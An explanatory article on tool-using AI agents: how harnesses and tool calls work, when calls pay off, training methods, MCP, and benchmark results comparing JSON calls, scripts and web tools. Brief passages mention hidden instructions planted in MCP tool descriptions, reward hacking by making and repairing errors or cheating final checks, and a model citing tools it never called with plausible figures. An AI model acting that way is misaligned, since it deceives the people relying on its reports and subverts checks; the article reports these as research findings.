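# Tool-using AI agents on long tasks: how they are built and tested, how they fail, and whether tools are essential to them

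## What a tool-using agent is and how one step of its work runs

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. It acts through tools, which are programs outside the model such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company database. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent can work on a single instruction through dozens or hundreds of actions without anyone stepping in.

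Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Developers often say that an agent is a model plus a harness, a shorthand that appears in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

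### The parts

The model is the part of the agent that has learned from data. It takes text as input and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. Anything it must take into account therefore has to be in the text it receives, which has a maximum length called the context window. In June 2023, OpenAI began selling a model with a window of 16,000 tokens, or about 20 pages (OpenAI, *Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Less than two years later, OpenAI (2025) ran a coding test on its o3 model with a window of 256,000 tokens.

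The model learns about a tool from its schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named tool with stated arguments. The harness is the software that sends text to the model, carries out its tool calls, manages what stays in the context window and sets permissions. Some developers call the harness "scaffolding", while others use that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions. A run's trajectory is the full record of its actions and their results.

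### One request, followed through the loop

Suppose someone in an accounts department types: "which of our customers in Lyon have unpaid invoices?" No amount of general training supplies the answer, since the ledger is private and changes daily. The harness sends the model the question along with a schema, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
name:        query_billing
description: Runs one read-only SQL query on the billing database.
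             Tables: customers (id, name, city),
             invoices (id, customer_id, amount, due_date, paid_on)
parameters:  sql (text, required)
```

The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name `query_billing` and an argument. The argument is a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, for customers in Lyon who have an invoice with no payment date. So far the model has only written text in an agreed format, and nothing has happened to the database. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the name and argument from the reply, checks that the agent has permission, runs the query and gets a result.

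The result may be empty. The harness still adds it to the conversation, then sends the question, the schema, the call and the empty result back to the model, which must then generate its next step. Every customer in Lyon may have paid, or the database may spell the city differently. In a poor run, the model stops here and confidently reports that nobody owes anything. In a better run, it writes a second call asking for every city name that begins with "ly" in any mixture of capitals, and the harness returns "LYON" and "Lyon 3e". A third call with those spellings returns four customers. The model then writes an answer without a tool call, which the harness treats as the signal to stop. A run can also end because the reply hits a length limit or the model refuses to continue.

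The model receives only the tool's schema and results, not the program behind the tool. If the accounts department fills in `paid_on` a week after the money arrives, the agent will list customers who have already paid as unpaid, unless the description mentions the delay. For this reason, OpenAI's *Function calling*, a similar guide, recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the tool correctly with only the description that the model gets. Developers can force every call to fit the schema's format, which prevents malformed requests but not a well-formed query for the wrong city.

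The harness usually runs on the developer's computers. For some common tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers and may repeat the loop several times before the developer sees anything. Either way, every action passes through ordinary software that can block it, log it or ask a person first, which gives the developer a place to intervene.

### What "long" means

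People call an agent's task long when it takes many steps, when it runs for a long time, or when it would take a person a long time. A task is often long by one of these measures but not by another. An agent that looks up 300 invoices one by one takes 300 steps but may finish in minutes. An agent that starts a large simulation may take two steps and wait all night. A program that would take a skilled developer a day to write may take a model a quarter of an hour.

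Confusing an agent's running time with the difficulty of the tasks it can complete leads to odd comparisons. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds, and as of early January 2026 only the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Around the same time, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. These findings are compatible because METR's figure, called a time horizon, measures difficulty by human working time, while Anthropic's measures the agent's own clock time in a setting where users interrupt and the agent pauses to ask questions.

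### From typed commands to trained habits

This loop predates the products that made it familiar. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and commands to search, follow a link, find a phrase, quote a passage, scroll, go back and finish. Any other output had no effect but still counted towards a limit of 100 actions. GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, but that version produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest.

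Search gave models information they lacked, and *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) also addressed calculation. In this system, built at the company AI21 Labs, a router passed each input to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. GPT-3 on its own added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only 9% of five-digit sums right. With a calculator attached, AI21's system added numbers of up to nine digits without error, after training on single-digit sums alone. When the researchers trained it on numerals and tested it on numbers spelled out as words, accuracy fell to 16%. Since the calculator did the arithmetic, all of those errors came from sending it the wrong request.

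The pattern that most later agents follow comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They describe an agent as receiving an observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and taking an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

holds everything so far. In the Lyon example $o_1$ is the question with its schema, $a_1$ the first query, $o_2$ the empty result and $a_2$ the query about spellings. ReAct's addition was to let the model write thoughts as well as actions, so that the set of available actions $A$ grows to $A \cup L$, with $L$ standing for all of language. A thought changes nothing outside the model. It only joins the context, where it can guide the next action: "the result is empty, so check how the city is spelled."

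Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, without further training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and gave it three actions: search for a Wikipedia article, look up a phrase in it, and finish. They limited runs to seven steps on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need at least two articles, and to five on FEVER, a set of claims to check.

| Method | HotpotQA, % exactly right | FEVER, % right |
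|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote over many reasoned answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Thinking between actions beat acting alone on both sets, but on HotpotQA a model that reasoned without tools did slightly better than ReAct. In a hand check of 200 HotpotQA runs, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. ReAct scored lower because it made other errors. Of its failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thought and action, and another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful.

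ReAct also did well in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where it beat trained systems by 34 percentage points with only one or two examples in its prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation that interleaved thoughts improved the model's planning. In its experiments, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt it. The objection is serious, but it has less force against the Wikipedia results, where the fetched text supplied facts that the model would otherwise have made up.

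Function calling became commercially available in June 2023, when OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to recognise when a request needed a tool and to write the call in a fixed format. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model turned a question about a client's orders last month into a database query. Developers could now describe a tool in a schema instead of collecting demonstrations, as the WebGPT team had done. Each data source still needed its own connection code, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed to replace with an open standard, MCP.

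Developers then began training models to do much of what they had used prompts for. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) divides the field's history into prompting a fixed model, training on examples of tool use (Toolformer, from 2023, is the best known case) and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, when to use a tool as well as how. If a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's, such a model can search for utility data, write code for a forecast and draw a graph, adjusting its approach as results come in. Training can also cover particular tool schemas. Anthropic advises developers to use its own schemas for jobs such as editing files, because Claude has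 trained on thousands of successful trajectories with them and handles them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing.

### What people use agents for

Programming was the first use of tool-using agents and is still a major one. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its developer platform around the start of 2026, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The sample somewhat exaggerates programming's lead because it counts individual calls, and programming agents make many small edits.

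The use of agents for office work has grown quickly since. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, an agent first built for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About a fifth were knowledge workers other than programmers, who mostly produced reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Business operations and text work also made up about half of all use in 1.2 million sessions of Anthropic's Claude Cowork from May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*.

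The tasks people give agents are also getting bigger. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had handed over at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. All these figures come from companies describing their own products, so they are better evidence of what people ask agents to do than of how well the agents do it.

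### A lasting part, or a patch?

Researchers have disagreed from the start about why models need tools. In the survey *Augmented Language Models*, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues at Meta (2023) attributed many of the errors that tools correct to "a fundamental defect" of language models, which have to predict text from one set of learned parameters and a limited context. If that is right, tools may be a patch, and better models should need fewer of them. But Karpas and colleagues had earlier named two separate problems, that models lack access to some information and that they are badly suited to some kinds of calculation. A better model might learn to do the calculations itself, but without tools it still couldn't find out which customers in Lyon paid this morning or send a reminder to those who hadn't. So a calculator may mostly make up for a weakness of present models, while access to a company's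 ledger may be part of what makes a system capable.

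## Deciding when a tool call is worth making

At every step, an agent can either call a tool or answer from what the model learned in training. In the Lyon example the choice is easy, since the ledger is private. It is harder when the answer might have been in the model's training data. For example, the model may have learned a supplier's address, but the supplier may have moved since. A search would find the current address, but searches cost money and take time, and sometimes their results make a correct answer worse.

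### Necessity, utility and affordability

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, split the decision into three parts. Necessity is whether the model would do badly without the tool. Utility is how much the tool would improve the answer, and affordability is whether the call is worth making given its price or a limit on the number of calls. They define the utility of a call on question $x$ as

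$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{tool}}(x) - s_{\text{none}}(x),$$

where $s_{\text{tool}}$ and $s_{\text{none}}$ are the scores of the model's answers with and without the tool. If the agent can afford only $K$ calls, it should spend them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive gains.

Suppose a wrong answer costs an accounts department \$2 in staff time and a web search costs \$0.05. If $p_0$ is the chance of a correct answer without the search and $p_1$ the chance with it, the expected gain is $2(p_1 - p_0)$ dollars. The search pays for itself if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2.5 percentage points. With invented probabilities, four questions might look like this:

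| Question | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does "net 30" mean on an invoice? | 0.99 | 0.98 | −\$0.02 | −\$0.07 |
| What is this supplier's current address? | 0.30 | 0.90 | \$1.20 | \$1.15 |
| When was our largest supplier founded? | 0.90 | 0.95 | \$0.10 | \$0.05 |
| Why has this customer stopped paying? | 0.05 | 0.06 | \$0.02 | −\$0.03 |

The agent should search for the address and the founding date, or only the address if it has one search left. It needs the most help with the last question, but a search isn't worthwhile because the web is unlikely to have the answer.

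In practice the agent doesn't know either probability. The probabilities also differ between models, so a developer can't write one list of questions that need a tool for all models. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, criticise earlier research for treating the need for a tool as a property of the question alone.

### How well models judge a call

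To find out how well models decide when to call a tool, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question without the tool, with a tool call required, and with the choice left to the model. In the main task, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The score was the share of factual claims in the paragraph that a second model, with web access, judged correct.

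The table shows some of the results. The percentages are the share of questions on which the model called the tool, and the last column is calculated as if the model called the tool only where doing so raised the score.

| Model and task | No tool | Always call | Model's choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, names | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B, names | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
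| GPT-5.5, names | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, real user queries | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.66 (36%) |
| GPT-5.5, single-fact questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| GPT-5.5, chains of multiplications | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

Models used tools both too little and too much. Mistral never searched for a name, although searching every time would have raised its score by 0.13. GPT-5.5 used the calculator on two-thirds of the multiplication problems, when only about one in a hundred needed it.

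Searching can make a model's output less accurate, as it did for "Sky Blue". Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and made no factual errors. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With those results in its context, the model wrote about football instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

The researchers also asked each model whether it needed help, without describing the tool. The answers changed with the wording of the question and often did not predict what the model did. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help. In another test with a different search engine, searching would have improved 173 of GPT-OSS-120B's 500 answers, but the model searched in only 79 of those cases. It also made 65 searches that did not improve the answer.

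The "best possible" scores probably overstate what better decisions could achieve, because they take the better of two answers after the fact and so include some differences due to chance. The models also had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which may have limited how much searching could help.

Most models exceeded their budget even when the prompt stated the price of a call and how many calls remained. When they had to work out how many remained themselves, none kept its tool use under control. A developer who needs a firm limit should therefore enforce it in the harness.

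For most of the models tested, a small classifier using the model's internal activations predicted need better than the model's own statements did. When searches were capped at 40% of the names, using this classifier to choose which names to search raised one Qwen model's score from 0.74 to 0.78. But on word problems with large numbers, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral often got these problems wrong without the calculator, but it did even worse with it, scoring 0.28 when forced to use it every time. Utility is harder to predict than need because it also depends on the tool's result and how well the model would handle it.

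### Learning from text

Developers can also train a model to decide when to call a tool. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method in *Toolformer*, aiming to avoid collecting human examples on a large scale. They gave GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, a few demonstrations of each of five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search. GPT-J then inserted possible calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict, and trained the model on the text with those calls included.

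For a call $c_i$ at position $i$ with result $r_i$, they measured how badly the model predicted the tokens $x_i, x_{i+1}, \ldots$ that followed, given some added text $z$:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}).$$

The weights $w$ fall to zero after five tokens, so a result has to help almost immediately. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $z$ contains the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The second comparison ensures that the improvement comes from the tool's answer, and that the wording of the question alone doesn't account for it. The researchers kept a call if

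$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that they chose for each tool.

Toolformer gives the example "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A calculator call just before "29%" divides 400 by 1400 and returns 0.29. Suppose this raises the probability of the token "29" from 0.05 to 0.80 and changes nothing else. The first token after the call has a weight of one third, so the loss falls by $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln(0.80/0.05) \approx 0.92$. The call would be kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the number of examples with calculator calls from 3,680 to 994.

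This criterion measures utility, and $\tau$ sets the minimum gain. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, Toolformer beat the best comparison model of the same size by between 5 and 19 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. However, it called the question-answering tool on 98% of these statements, partly because the decoding rule started a call whenever the call marker was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The results therefore show that the tool was useful, but they give little evidence about whether the model had learned when not to call it. The method also scored each call separately against existing text, so it could not teach a model to plan a series of calls.

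### Learning from whole tasks

Reinforcement learning can train a series of calls together. In a common version, a model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the text of above-average runs more likely and that of below-average runs less likely. Hu and colleagues cite Search-R1, a system that was rewarded only for its final answers and learned to reword its queries and combine information from several searches.

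A run's final score doesn't show which tool calls helped. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) notes that when an answer based on search is wrong, it is often unclear whether the search failed or the model misused the results. Training on the final score gives every call in a run the same credit, so it rewards pointless calls in successful runs and discourages useful ones in failed runs.

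In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers encourages unnecessary tool calls. The number of turns with tool calls rose by 65% during such training. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 67% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 61% in one with 32 billion, without loss of accuracy.

They also used school mathematics problems to test whether extra calls do harm. On problems that Gemini 3 usually solved without tools, its accuracy fell from 98% to 86% when tools were available. On the harder ones, it rose from 12% to 63%. Part of each change may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the problems by the same tool-free scores they used as the baseline. Most of the other models also did worse on the easy problems when they had tools.

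Rewarding only the final answer can also discourage tool calls, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows. Suppose a model attempts a problem four times, with the same number of turns each time, and succeeds twice. After the usual scaling, every token in a successful run gets a credit of +1 and every token in a failed run gets −1. If each successful run contains 20 tokens of tool calls and each failed run contains 60, the total credit for tool calls is $2 \times 20 - 2 \times 60 = -80$. Training then discourages the calls overall, even if every one of them worked. Failed runs contain extra calls because agents tend to try again after a call fails, and the penalty also falls on the retries that succeed.

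In an experiment with a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, accuracy on mathematics rose at first and then fell below that of a version without tools. The model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully. The proposed remedy has three parts:

- It cancels the penalty on tool calls whenever their average credit for a problem is negative.
- It compares attempts at the same problem with and without tools, and favours whichever approach scored better.
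- It continues to train the model on calls from earlier successful runs.

The second part in effect estimates a call's utility from the model's own attempts. Together, the changes raised average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 points for this model and by 4.6 points for a model half its size. Both models are small, so the gain for larger ones could be quite different.

Rewarding particular actions along the way can create new problems. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a small bonus for correct answers that used a tool for zooming in on images. The bonus increased calls both on questions the model could already answer and on those it couldn't. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) points out that if fixing errors is rewarded, a model may increase its total reward by making a mistake and then repairing it. It proposes limiting the credit for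 a repair to an amount set by the penalty for the original error. No such scheme removes the risk that a model will cheat by passing the final check in a way the task forbids.

### Four failures and how to spot them

An agent can fail a task because it made the wrong decision about a tool or because it misused what the tool returned, and a low score doesn't distinguish the two. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably learned in training. For example, a stock-price tool returns \$247.83 when the training data suggest about \$180. An answer of \$180 after that call suggests that the model ignored the result. The model should answer the other 250 questions directly.

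A fixed set of rules and two language models classified each response by majority vote. The rates below cover 19 models. The first three are shares of the tasks that needed a tool, and the last is a share of the tasks that did not.

| Failure | What the trajectory contains | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a needed tool | No executed call before the answer or refusal | 19.0% | 11.8–28.5% |
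| Ignoring the result | A call and its result, but an answer that omits or contradicts the returned value | 2.8% | 0.7–30.4% |
| Inventing a result | A call and its result, but an answer with figures or other details that the tool never returned | 0.7% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Calling without need | A call on a question the model should answer directly | 0% | 0–98.4% |

The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly on 86% of the tasks that needed one. The most common failure for nearly every model was skipping the tool call, even though the instructions specified when to make one. The finance instructions explicitly prohibited answering from memory when the user wanted a specific value.

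Most models almost never made a needless call, which seems to conflict with the overuse that Wu and Zeng found. The results probably differ because these decisions were easier. The finance instructions, for instance, listed the kinds of conceptual question that needed no tool. Even so, Llama-3.1-70B made a needless call on 78% of the direct questions, while Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, made none. Soni concludes that how often a model makes needless calls depends heavily on how developers train it, and that size alone doesn't explain it.

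Someone who reads only the final answer can miss a skipped tool call. GLM-4-9B, which Soni left out of the main ranking, executed no proper calls on the tasks that needed them. In several cases it still named a tool as its source and gave a plausible figure. Someone checking an agent's work should look in the trajectory for an executed call, then compare the figures in the answer with the ones the tool returned.

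## Choosing how the model acts: structured calls, code, browsers and database queries

Suppose the accounts department now asks how much its customers in Lyon owe in total. An agent could call a function that returns one customer's balance, once for each customer. It could write a short program that makes those calls and adds up the results. If the accounting software offers no such function, the agent could open the software in a browser and click through the customers' pages. Or it could send the database one SQL query that calculates the total. The developer decides which of these the harness allows, and the choice affects the agent's cost, speed and the kinds of mistakes it makes.

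### Structured calls and MCP

Most agents act through structured calls, the kind that the agent made when it looked up unpaid invoices in Lyon. The usual format is JSON, a way of writing named fields as text. A call for one customer's balance might look like this:

```
{"name": "get_balance", "arguments": {"customer_id": 1042}}
```

The fixed format makes a call easy to check, so the harness can reject a customer number that contains letters. But the model has to write out every call, and every result enters its context, even one it only needs to pass to another tool.

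Someone also has to connect each tool to the harness. A company with five agent products and 20 data sources could need as many as 100 separate connectors. With the open standard MCP, it needs 25 programs: a client in each product and a server for each source. An MCP server is a program that stands between the agent and the data source, either on the same computer or elsewhere on a network. For the billing database, the exchange works as follows:

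1. The harness connects to the server and sends a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns the name, description and argument schema of each tool it offers.
3. The harness copies these schemas into the text it sends to the model.
4. When the model writes a tool call, the harness sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
5. The server runs the query and returns the result, which the harness adds to the context.

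MCP doesn't change the form in which the model receives schemas and results, so the model needs no information about MCP itself. The standard also doesn't improve a tool's bad description. Whoever runs the server writes the descriptions, so a hostile operator can hide instructions to the model in them.

### What hundreds of schemas cost

MCP makes tools easy to add, but each tool's schema takes up context even if the model never uses the tool. One collection of web tools, described below, has an average of 437 tools per website. If each schema is 200 tokens long, which is plausible for a tool with a few arguments, the tools for one average website would take up about 87,000 tokens.

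The harness sends these schemas again at every step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest current models, lists a price of \$8 per million input tokens. At that price, the schemas add about \$0.70 to each step, or \$70 to a run of 100 steps. Providers charge much less for text that they have recently processed and stored. At Anthropic's price of \$0.20 per million stored tokens, the schemas add about \$2.40 to the same run, excluding any charge for storing the text. The discount usually applies only if the beginning of the text stays the same, so a harness that adds or removes tools during a run can lose it. The stored schemas still take up space in the context window.

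Extra schemas could also lead the model to pick the wrong tool. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* with 14 models on 31 tasks. They first gave each model only the schemas it needed, then added others to bring the total to 128. With JSON calls, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.6% to 81.3%. But the added tools came from unrelated fields, and a model can probably ignore a weather tool more easily than a second, slightly different billing tool.

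A developer might instead keep the schemas in files and let the model look up the ones it needs. In the same experiment, a simple version of this did far worse. Average accuracy was 54.4% with only the relevant schemas and 22.4% with all 128. Patel and colleagues included it only as a reference point, and a better search method might do well. Still, a model that has to look up schemas can fail at the lookup before it calls any tool.

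### Calls written as code

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that calls tools as ordinary functions, and the harness runs it. If an earlier step has produced a list of the Lyon customers, the script for their total debt could be this short:

```
total = 0
for customer in lyon_customers:
    total += get_balance(customer_id=customer)
print(total)
```

For 40 customers, structured calls would put 40 requests and 40 balances in the context, and the model would still have to add up the balances. The script adds only its own text and one number to the context, and Python does the arithmetic. But a loop can also repeat a mistake. If the script sent payment reminders using a wrong list, it could send 40 letters before the model saw any result. The developer therefore needs to run scripts in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, and to apply the harness's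 permission checks to each tool call a script makes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early case for having models act by writing code in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. In their system, CodeAct, a model writes Python, sees the output or error message, and can revise its code on the next turn. For most models, the results were comparable to or better than those with actions written as JSON or plain text, with success rates up to 20 percentage points higher and up to 30% fewer actions needed.

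Patel and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested whether code also helps newer models with ordinary function calling. They used 14 models dating from November 2024 to July 2026. Each model attempted 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, once with JSON calls and once with a Python script. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments. A separate set of 52 tasks tested chains, in which each call depends on the one before. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

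| Model | Main test, JSON | Main test, scripts | Chains, JSON | Chains, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9 | 85.8 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |
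| GPT-5-nano | 66.7 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Average | 78.6 | 77.0 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

On the main test, scripts beat JSON for ten models and tied for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts, mainly because they wrote the characters `\n`, a code for a line break, where the script needed an actual new line, and Python rejected the script. These three models bring the average for scripts below that for JSON across all 14 models. The other 11 average 82.3% with scripts and 78.0% with JSON.

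The line-break error might do less damage in a working agent. Patel and colleagues ended each run after the script had executed, so the model could not read the error message and try again, whereas in CodeAct it can.

They conclude that success with scripts depends on a model's generation, but the release dates only partly support this. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, made the line-break error, while the older GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. The three GPT-5.6 models gained between 4 and 11 points from scripts, but they had all scored lower with JSON than the much older GPT-4o, so their gains may be due as much to weak JSON calls as to good code.

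Scripts have a clearer advantage when a task has a very high fan-out, meaning that it needs a very large number of independent calls at once. On 32 tasks that needed between 7 and 48 calls, ten models scored 100% in both formats, while GPT-5 scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with scripts. Patel and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 larger tasks. With JSON it made every call on tasks of up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With scripts it scored 100% at both 72 and 100. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 100 JSON calls without error, so the limit doesn't apply to every model that uses JSON.

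Token use also depends on the number of calls. Scripts need longer instructions, so they used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and scripts used 3,535.

The evidence on chains is weaker. Patel and colleagues report that scripts led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7, then the perimeter of a square whose sides are that long. The test's functions only returned their own arguments, so the script couldn't get the circumference from the first call. The model wrote the formula into the script itself and passed 43.98 to the second function. A model can do this for geometry, but it can't work out a customer's balance from general knowledge. The experiment therefore didn't test the main attraction of scripts in real use, which is that they can pass one tool's result directly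 to the next.

The samples were also small. Only ten chains had 13 or more calls, and the margin of error for each model's overall score on chains was between about 5 and 13 points. Averaged over all 14 models, JSON scored 87.9% and scripts 85.3%. GPT-4.1's line-break errors account for that gap, and without GPT-4.1, scripts lead by 88.8% to 87.1%. JSON did better for seven models and scripts for six, with GPT-5 tied. Patel and colleagues write that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON in every experiment, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points lower with scripts on chains. Speed is a better argument for scripts here. They finished the chains faster for 13 of the 14 models, often in about half the time, although they used 1.5 times as many input tokens.

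A developer can use different formats for different jobs. Scripts suit a job such as reading 300 balances, if the model reliably writes code that runs. For a single payment, a structured call is a good fit because a person may want to approve it.

### Clicking through pages or calling a site's functions

Many programs offer no functions for an agent to call, but nearly all display an interface on screen. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, says the appeal of a model that can operate software as a person does is that developers don't have to build a separate connection for each application. At each step the model receives a screenshot, a text description of the page's structure, or both, and chooses an action such as clicking a button or typing in a box. A search that takes one function call may take many clicks this way. Each click requires another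 call to the model, which makes the process slow, and adds another chance of error.

Researchers have tried to shorten the process by giving web agents ready-made functions. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested when this helps by running three existing agent systems, each with and without its tools, on five models from 2025. Their main test used 764 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, set on simulated websites that include a shop, a map and a discussion forum.

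Hybrid-Agent's tools were functions that human developers had written for the sites, with an average of 437 per site. In the other two systems, a model wrote the tools, mostly by turning useful sequences of browser actions into functions. GPT-4o wrote an average of 88 per site for SkillWeaver, and GPT-5-mini wrote 8 per site for WALT. The table shows the percentage of WebArena tasks solved without and then with tools.

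| Model | Hybrid-Agent | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 52.9 → 50.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 46.2 → 46.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 24.4 → 28.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 44.5 → 46.6 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 35.3 → 40.2 |

The human-made functions raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. Model-written tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. In a further test on one site per system, tools written by GPT-5 raised GPT-5-nano's scores by 8 and 12 points but GPT-5's own by only about 1 point.

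Changes other than adding functions can also improve a web agent. GPT-5 solved more tasks in WALT by clicking, without any tools, than it did in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds of tools. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the systems differ in several ways. One difference is that Hybrid-Agent normally gives the model no screenshots. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots on two sites, Hybrid-Agent's scores rose by 7.1 and 3.8 points without tools, and by 2.2 and 1.0 points with them.

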